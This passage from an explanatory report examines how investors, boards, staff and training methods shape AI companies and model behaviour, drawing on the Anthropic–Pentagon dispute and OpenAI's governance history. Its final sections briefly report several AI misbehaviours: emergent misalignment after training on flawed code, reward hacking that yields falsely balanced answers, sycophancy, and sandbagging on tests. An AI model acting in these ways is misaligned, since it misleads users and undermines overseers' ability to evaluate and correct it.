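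The company's leaders chose these commitments because they needed the computing power to compete, so funder pressure alone doesn't explain them. But a decision to buy it in 2026 limits what they or their successors can refuse later.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Private persuasion is the hardest kind of influence to study because the people involved rarely publish their conversations. One well-documented exception is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which both sides were airing in public by January 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the main facts.

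US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons operate without human control. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

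Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that the two categories contained grey areas and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models.

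On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label aimed mainly at foreign adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

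The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with the company. Two formal letters followed, each designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a different law. The government had never given that label to an American company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

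### What the investors wanted

The lost contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. A ban covering every military contractor would have been far more serious, because sales to businesses made up about 80% of that revenue. Investors mostly tried to prevent the wider ban, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, which cited seven people who knew about the discussions.

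Amodei spoke with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors also approached people they knew in the administration. In talks with Anthropic, they expressed support but wanted the company to reach a settlement. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person described the trouble as "an ego and diplomacy problem".

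Investors were more guarded in public. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. One investor told Albergotti that speaking out might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet, so investors' silence is poor evidence of disapproval. On 4 March an industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth with concerns about such designations, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

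A few smaller investors gave their views openly. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap told Mathews that he disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital backed Amodei, as did Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital. Hable expected Amodei's stance to be good for business, but said it was the right thing to do even if it wasn't.

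Some of those who wanted a settlement also thought that Amodei could not be seen to give in. They told Reuters that giving in would alienate a core group of employees and consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, which was some evidence for the point about consumers. Axios had earlier reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon at all. So an investor who cared only about returns could have had good reason to support the refusal.

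### How the case has gone

Anthropic kept both restrictions and sued. It had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court.

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The court also noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

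Anthropic has done worse in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had acted reasonably because an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

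Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. This designation stands for now. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on department work. These restrictions are much narrower than the ban on all commercial dealings that Hegseth first announced and investors most feared.

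Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the company has kept growing. Annualised revenue rose from about $19 billion in early March to more than $47 billion in May, and the May funding round valued the company at two and a half times its February price. Iconiq, which had looked for a compromise in March, apparently co-led that round, judging by the announcement on GIC's website. But the risk remains, and before the public offering Anthropic warned buyers that its safety positions could bring "political backlash", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

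### Did the investors have any influence?

On one reading, investors had very little power. Anthropic's two restrictions predated the dispute, and Amodei had publicly refused to drop them before the investor contacts that Reuters described in early March. Anthropic then kept them through the government's ban, a defeat in court and a public offering. A threat by investors to withhold money would not have been very convincing when others were willing to invest at a much higher price.

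Alternatively, investors may have influenced Anthropic's tone and its efforts to settle, but not its policy. Some had complained about Amodei's manner, and on 3 March he assured investors that Anthropic would keep working towards a solution. After winning in August, the company spoke of "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

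The court documents weaken this explanation of Anthropic's tone. On 15 January, well before the dispute became a crisis, Amodei wrote to the department that Anthropic had "tremendous respect and deference" for its military expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic was already conciliatory in private, so investor pressure isn't needed to explain its later politeness. There is better evidence that investors played a part in the attempts to settle, because several of them lobbied officials or tried to organise a compromise themselves. It is unknown whether this changed anything.

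Most likely, investors helped look for a way out but had no visible effect on the two restrictions. This doesn't mean they are powerless in general, because in this case they disagreed with one another, the contract was small, and many of them thought Anthropic would lose staff and customers if it gave in. Investors would have a much better chance of changing a policy that most of them opposed, at a company that needed their money to pay its next computing bill.

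## What does OpenAI's history show about money, boards and staff?

For most of its existence, OpenAI has needed more money than it could easily raise, so its funders were in a stronger position than Anthropic's were in 2026. Its founders, funders, directors and staff have fought over who was in charge. Many of their private messages became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in spring 2026. Nearly every witness stood to gain from a particular version of events, so emails from the time are generally better evidence than later testimony.

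### Musk and the researchers, 2015–2018

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December they founded OpenAI as a non-profit with Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk already doubted the structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published.

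Musk also wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. The shortfall did not seem serious at first. In early 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produced such ideas, and that huge computing clusters mattered less.

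He soon changed his mind. In June 2017, when OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, Sutskever reported that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware could eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The researchers had learned from their experiments that they needed a very rich backer, and Sutskever wrote that funding was the biggest factor outside OpenAI's direct control.

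That summer Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they couldn't agree on who should control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50–60% of the shares. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman testified that Musk first suggested 90%, and that the figure later came down but "always was a majority".

Under Musk's plan for the board, his group of investors would appoint four directors and the other founders three, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. But a new director would need the support of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their majority indefinitely. He may have sincerely intended to give up control, but the plan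 would not have required him to.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire, but would not accept a structure that could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. They admitted they had not pushed on control earlier because they thought their equity was good enough. They did not fully trust Altman either, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

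Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs, according to OpenAI. In October Musk's liaison, Shivon Zilis, relayed new terms. Musk wanted two more board seats, and promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time or recruit colleagues away, but they never agreed. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Sutskever testified that this "would kill a dream", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Musk left in February 2018, convinced that OpenAI could not compete with Google.

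The researchers had prevailed over their largest donor. In notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman recorded Musk's complaint that he had provided 70% of the cash. But Musk had no shares to vote, and he kept asking these researchers to promise to stay because he wanted them in particular and could not easily replace them. He could cut off their money, but with Hoffman's help they did not have to give in just to pay salaries.

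Their motives were mixed. Brockman wrote in his journal that autumn, "the true answer is that we want him out", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The second entry came up at the trial, where he testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its own defence, but the September email is still good evidence that the researchers really feared giving one person control. They sent it to Musk years before any lawsuit, and it contains several admissions that embarrass them.

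### A donor with a board seat

Another donor had gained a say in OpenAI's affairs before those negotiations began. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance work. OpenAI had originally asked for safety research funding, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal.

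Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant depended more on the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety than on the money itself. Karnofsky's role was to be much more active than a donor's normally is. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

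The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, assumed that $30 million meant little to OpenAI. He concluded that the two organisations were really exchanging approval, with Open Philanthropy endorsing OpenAI as a safety venture and OpenAI giving it a board seat in return. The emails published later weaken his assumption, because $10 million would have paid for more than half of the hardware plan that Sutskever sent Musk four months after the grant. Hoffman may still have been right that OpenAI also valued the endorsement.

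Karnofsky was also close to people he would oversee. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped him learn what was going on at OpenAI, but they made him less independent.

It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but no well-documented decision shows that it did. Karnofsky had one vote and could be present when directors discussed safety. He remained a director after Musk left, although Musk had donated more than Open Philanthropy.

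### Microsoft's money and computers

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell shares in its future profits. The non-profit was in charge of the company, so on paper OpenAI could take investors' money without giving them control. The company capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Altman explained in a 2022 message that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

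Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The first investment was 33 times Open Philanthropy's grant. By late 2018 Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and in 2020 Microsoft received an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that only Microsoft could commercialise OpenAI's technology for a period of 6–12 months, according to Particle News.

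Microsoft's $13 billion investment therefore gave it no vote on OpenAI's board, although a donor had received one for $30 million in 2017. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, but Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. In 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had hired the young Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up as the more powerful company. GeekWire reports that Nadella limited this risk by making sure that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and kept building its own expertise.

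The money also gave Microsoft a strong interest in OpenAI's commercial success. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the company's board to expect a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. According to a footnote, the return could grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in four years. Nadella stressed in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

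It is harder to settle whether the money changed OpenAI's direction. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on products. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she accepted that commercial AI needed enormous computing power, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever disagreed about the need for capital. He told the court that without funding "there is no big computer", and compared the difference in capability to that between an ant and a cat.

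The disagreement is about what the mission required. OpenAI had little choice but to find a funder like Microsoft if it could help humanity only by building the most capable systems itself, but depending on a funder was a choice if it could have helped through safety research and public advice. Sutskever's emails show that the founders had believed since 2017, before Microsoft invested, that OpenAI had to build the systems itself. Microsoft made the commercial route possible and gained from it, but it did not have to persuade OpenAI's leaders to take it.

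### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 six people sat on the non-profit's board, which had full legal authority over the business. They were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever (by then chief scientist), AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Sutskever had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Directors left for various reasons until he had that majority. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would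 find a way to make the discussions go away.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One charge concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new model. Murati testified that Altman had not told the truth about whether the model needed a review by OpenAI's internal safety board, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. The board therefore had a witness to a serious safety complaint, but it acted before anyone had investigated properly.

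Toner and McCauley had their own concerns. The Verge Today (2026) reports that Toner testified about a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes. McCauley was initially cautiously optimistic that the non-profit structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if management kept directors informed, and she came to doubt that directors could believe what Altman told them. Any board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it is in a difficult position, because it has to seek evidence from the chief executive's own subordinates.

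On 16 November all four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, and they announced it the next day, a Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported for The Information that at least two employees asked Sutskever at a hurried staff meeting whether the dismissal was a coup or a hostile takeover. On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman.

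### Why the board gave way

A board that dismisses a chief executive still needs its researchers and engineers to keep working, and it can't force them to. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

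Sutskever and Murati both signed, so the board lost the support of the two people who had supplied most of its new evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever testified he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave much the same reason. Neither said that the complaints about Altman had been false. Signing therefore did not always show confidence in Altman, and some employees may simply have thought his return was the only way to keep OpenAI together.

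Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Nadella had not known about Altman's dismissal in advance and feared that many employees would leave for Google, Musk's xAI or a new company. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had reportedly done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft also had the computers and rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there sooner than almost anywhere else. Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* reports that Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. He had little need to demand it, because Microsoft would keep working with Altman whether or not the board reinstated him.

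Many employees did not want to move to Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relies on reporting by Business Insider, describes staff who saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. The directors could have treated the threat to leave as a bluff, but if they had been wrong, they would have been left in charge of an almost empty company.

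Staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and employees had not yet been paid. During the crisis Thrive pressed ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Even employees who didn't care about Altman therefore had a strong financial reason to sign the letter. This doesn't prove that greed drove the revolt, because loyalty to Altman and fear for the company were also reasons to sign.

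Investors may have helped with the letter. Fortune (2023) reported a claim that a venture capital firm had helped draft it, while Murati testified that staff, not Microsoft, organised it. Both can be true, since Microsoft is not a venture capital firm. Outsiders probably didn't start the revolt, given how many staff signed within a day.

The directors made all this worse by explaining very little. Nadella testified that he could not get clear reasons from them. According to reports that reached McCauley, Altman and Brockman were telling employees that there had been "an evil coup", and employees had no evidence to weigh against that account. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction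 could be consistent with its mission. That is a defensible view of a non-profit's duties, but it had no hope of persuading people who had spent years building the company.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, adds that the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company.

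The staff's threat to leave probably decided the outcome. Microsoft's offer and the share sale mattered mainly because they made the threat more credible and gave more people a reason to join it. A clear public explanation of the board's complaints might have split the staff, and the board could have found a successor staff would accept if it had moved more slowly. A good explanation alone is less likely to have been enough, because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone and the share sale was two weeks away.

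Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. OpenAI announced that the new board would include a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Altman and others also privately asked Nadella about possible directors, and he objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that OpenAI could have ignored him, but Microsoft, the largest investor, had more access to the board after the crisis than before. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than those they replaced.

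### The restructuring and the trial

OpenAI next changed its 2019 deal with investors. It had planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, partly because of talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Under the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the non-profit kept formal control through its power to appoint the company's directors, and received ordinary shares. The restructuring also removed the caps on returns, so Microsoft and the other investors could keep gains that would once have gone to the non-profit.

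Whether the non-profit got a fair price is disputed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk that in both 2023 and 2025 the non-profit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the non-profit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money. His point is sound, because a large stake can still be too small, but his opinion relied on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

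Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion paid to charity, Altman off the board and the for-profit structure undone. Quartz (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged knowing about early discussions of a for-profit company but testified that Altman had reassured him at the time. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he said he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to letting it overshadow the non-profit. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain only a non-profit and that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor.

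Brockman's journal helped both sides. In November 2017 he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the non-profit without Musk, which sounds very much like what happened later. But OpenAI created its for-profit company more than a year after Musk left, and sent him the announcement in advance. Musk asked only that the announcement make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

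On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the trial did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal would be difficult, because whether he sued in time was a question of fact and Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. No ruling on an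 appeal appears to have followed by early December.

### Which lessons hold beyond OpenAI?

As at Anthropic, a funder's power depended less on how much it had already given than on how hard that funder would be to replace. Musk had provided most of OpenAI's cash in 2017 but lost the dispute over control because someone else could pay the salaries. Researchers who reject one funder's terms may still face the same problem later, since the next funder will have terms too.

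The events of November 2023 are a less reliable guide to other companies. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees, most of whom would soon be able to sell shares at a very high price. Its largest investor could hire them all and already had rights to their work. Thousands of employees would find it harder to organise a nearly unanimous threat to quit, and few employers could take them all at once. Staff at a listed company can also sell shares on the open market, so their money would not depend on one investor going ahead with a sale. Meta and SpaceX could not face the same crisis while their chief executives hold most of the votes.

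The directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can dismiss its chief executive. If they ever tried, they would need sources of information other than the chief executive, reasons they could give to staff and investors, and a successor whom the technical staff would work for. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss their chief executive but had none of these things. A board that prepared them might well succeed where OpenAI's failed, so the OpenAI case doesn't show that boards can never remove a popular founder.

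A written mission is also weak protection if the people who care about it have no practical way to enforce it. Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, but when he asked a court to enforce what he believed it had promised, he was too late. Open Philanthropy gave less and secured its board seat before it paid, but the seat carried only one vote. The attorneys general had no financial stake in OpenAI, but they had more effect on its final structure than either donor because the law let them object before the restructuring was complete.

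## Who can change how a model behaves?

Changing how a model behaves requires access to the text it learns from, the training that shapes it, or the instructions and filters around it. Technical staff have that access, and they usually follow policies that executives have approved. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman could vote to replace OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not directly change ChatGPT's answers by voting.

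### The means of changing a model

Companies rarely publish how long each kind of change takes, so the times in this table are rough.

| Means | Who sets it | Who carries it out | Time to take effect | Precision | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Researchers, within legal limits | Engineers | Months | Low | Pretrain again or return to an older model |
| Pretraining choices, such as model size | Executives and senior researchers | Researchers and engineers | Months | Very low | Pretrain again or return to an older model |
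| Post-training | Researchers, following company policy | Researchers, engineers and graders | Days to weeks | Moderate | Restore the previous weights |
| Document of intended behaviour | A small group of staff, with executives' approval | Researchers, through post-training | Weeks to months | Depends on the training | Rewrite the text and retrain |
| System prompt | Product and model behaviour staff | An engineer | Minutes to hours | High for simple instructions | Delete the edit |
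| Filters | Safety teams | Engineers | Hours to weeks | High on narrow topics, with some false alarms | Adjust them or switch them off |
| Usage rules | Policy staff and lawyers | Enforcement teams | Days | Depends on detection | Change the rules and restore accounts |

Pretraining choices mostly affect what a model knows and can do. Developers don't make a model larger to change the views it expresses on abortion, for example. Choosing the training data is more selective, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists data filtering as a way to remove specific knowledge that could enable severe harm. But engineers have to filter the data before training begins, so they may not discover a mistake until months later.

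Post-training acts on behaviour more directly. Researchers choose the example answers and the reward signal, which is the score that training tries to raise. If another model assigns the scores using written guidelines, the people who write those guidelines have a lot of influence, because the model applies even a slight preference for confident answers over cautious ones to an enormous number of outputs. A company that has kept the old weights can quickly reverse a bad update. OpenAI did this within days in April 2025, after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT too flattering.

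The system prompt is a set of written instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Editing it does not change the model's weights, so new conversations can follow the new text almost at once. The software can also add instructions only in certain situations, which Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists among its safeguards. Businesses that build products on a model usually write their own system prompts, so if the model's developer edits the prompt for its own app, the change may not reach those businesses' customers.

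Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. They can block answers that training has failed to prevent. Anthropic's 2024 plans, still listed on its website (Anthropic, 2026), include some filters that check an answer while Claude is writing it and others that look for misuse afterwards. If staff could not immediately fix a new way around the safeguards, they would adjust Claude's prompt in the meantime. Anthropic also planned to adjust the safeguards for customers it had vetted, so two customers could get different behaviour from the same weights.

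Usage rules restrict the people who use a model, and they work only if the company can detect violations. According to OpenAI (2025), the teams that write its usage rules also monitor how people use its models, act against violations and pass what they learn to the safety teams working on earlier stages of development. Anthropic could not monitor the Defense Department's use of Claude in this way.

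### Who writes down how a model should behave?

Anthropic's constitution is a long public document describing the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. The version published in January 2026 names its main contributors. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts. Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, also contributed. Olah and Kaplan are co-founders, so two of the seven people who control the founders' votes helped write Claude's principles. Outside investors are not known to have helped draft them.

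The constitution affects Claude only through training. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution's principles matter, drafts answers that follow them and ranks alternative answers. Anthropic's researchers then train new models on this material. They also decide how much weight this material gets against other aims, such as success at programming, so they could change Claude's behaviour without altering a word of the constitution. Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training or data that conflict with the public constitution. This would help to detect such changes.

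OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. Joanne Jang, then its product lead for model behaviour, helped to develop it. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and changed some passages in response, but it chose which changes to make. The Model Spec gives priority first to OpenAI's rules, then to instructions from businesses that build on the model, then to instructions from users. An airline can therefore stop its customer service assistant from discussing politics, but it cannot let the assistant do anything that OpenAI prohibits outright.

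Google relies more on separate policies about harmful content and prohibited uses. It says that internal and external experts helped develop these policies, and that its staff use post-training to make the models follow the content policies.

When a company publishes a description of how it wants its model to behave, outsiders can compare the model's answers with that description. They still can't see the reward signals, so they often can't tell whether a bad answer came from a deliberate choice, a training mistake or an edited prompt.

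### Three ways to change a political answer

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and it usually says yes. The company wants it to explain the main arguments and let users decide.

The quickest method is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to present the main positions on contested political questions without recommending one. An engineer could write this in minutes, try it on a few hundred questions and deploy it the same day. It would probably work when users asked directly about the minimum wage. But the model might also start giving two sides to questions with well-established answers, such as whether vaccines cause autism. The model's old preference could still show when a user asked for a speech or a list of reliable sources. If the new sentence caused trouble, the engineer could delete it.

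Retraining on new examples would take longer. Researchers might prepare several thousand political questions with the kind of answer they want, or write guidelines for a model that grades answers. They would then train the model for a few days and test whether it had become worse at anything else. The new behaviour would also appear in products from businesses that write their own prompts, and it would probably hold up better in long conversations. However, researchers would have to decide what a balanced answer looks like in every example. If most of the examples came from American politics, the model might remain one-sided about India. Restoring the old weights would undo the change and any improvements from the same update.

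The company could also change the pretraining data by removing articles that support a higher minimum wage or adding articles that oppose it. Engineers would need to classify a huge amount of text and wait for the next pretraining run. Removing articles would also remove economic evidence and history that the model needs to explain the debate. The model's answer might still not change, because it can pick up a political attitude from text that never mentions wages, and graders can introduce one later during post-training.

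A sensible company would edit the prompt first, add better examples to its next update and leave the pretraining data alone. One engineer may be able to edit the prompt alone, while a new pretraining run needs a large team and executives willing to pay for it. This also makes the prompt the easiest method to misuse, and edits to Grok's prompt have measurably shifted its political answers.

### Why training gives incomplete control

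In an ordinary program, a programmer can find the line that produces an unwanted result and rewrite it. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them is a rule about a particular topic, such as the minimum wage. In reinforcement learning, researchers choose the questions and the scoring method, but the software adjusts the weights, and nobody chooses the internal process that produces the answers.

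The training software adjusts the model to raise its average score, and it reinforces any habit that does so. If graders prefer balanced answers, and these tend to be long, the model may learn to write long answers as well as balanced ones. It may also learn to sound balanced while favouring one side, if graders miss the difference. Researchers can reduce this problem with more varied examples and better graders, but they cannot write an example for every question users will ask.

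A change can also spread far beyond its intended subject, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They chose every example but couldn't control what the model learned from them. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics, yet the retrained model gave some people harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers of this sort about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

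In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, xAI's new model, often searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about political subjects such as abortion and immigration, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Its system prompt did not tell it to search for his opinions, and it didn't search for them when someone asked about the best type of mango. Asking whom "one" should support also produced a more detailed answer from a wider range of sources than asking whom Grok supported.

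The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the behaviour, thought Grok had probably inferred that Musk's views were relevant from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. The company gave a similar explanation. Someone at xAI may have deliberately trained Grok to follow Musk, but the behaviour could have arisen without that. Within days, xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to reason independently. This was much faster than training the tendency out, and xAI said that a fix to the model itself was still in progress.

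Testing can find many such problems before release, but it covers only a sample of possible conversations. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging when it makes the results of a safety or capability test misleading, and lists it as a subject for further research. The people who train a model have more control over its behaviour than a director or an investor and can usually push it in the direction they want, but they still have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

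### What one employee changed at xAI

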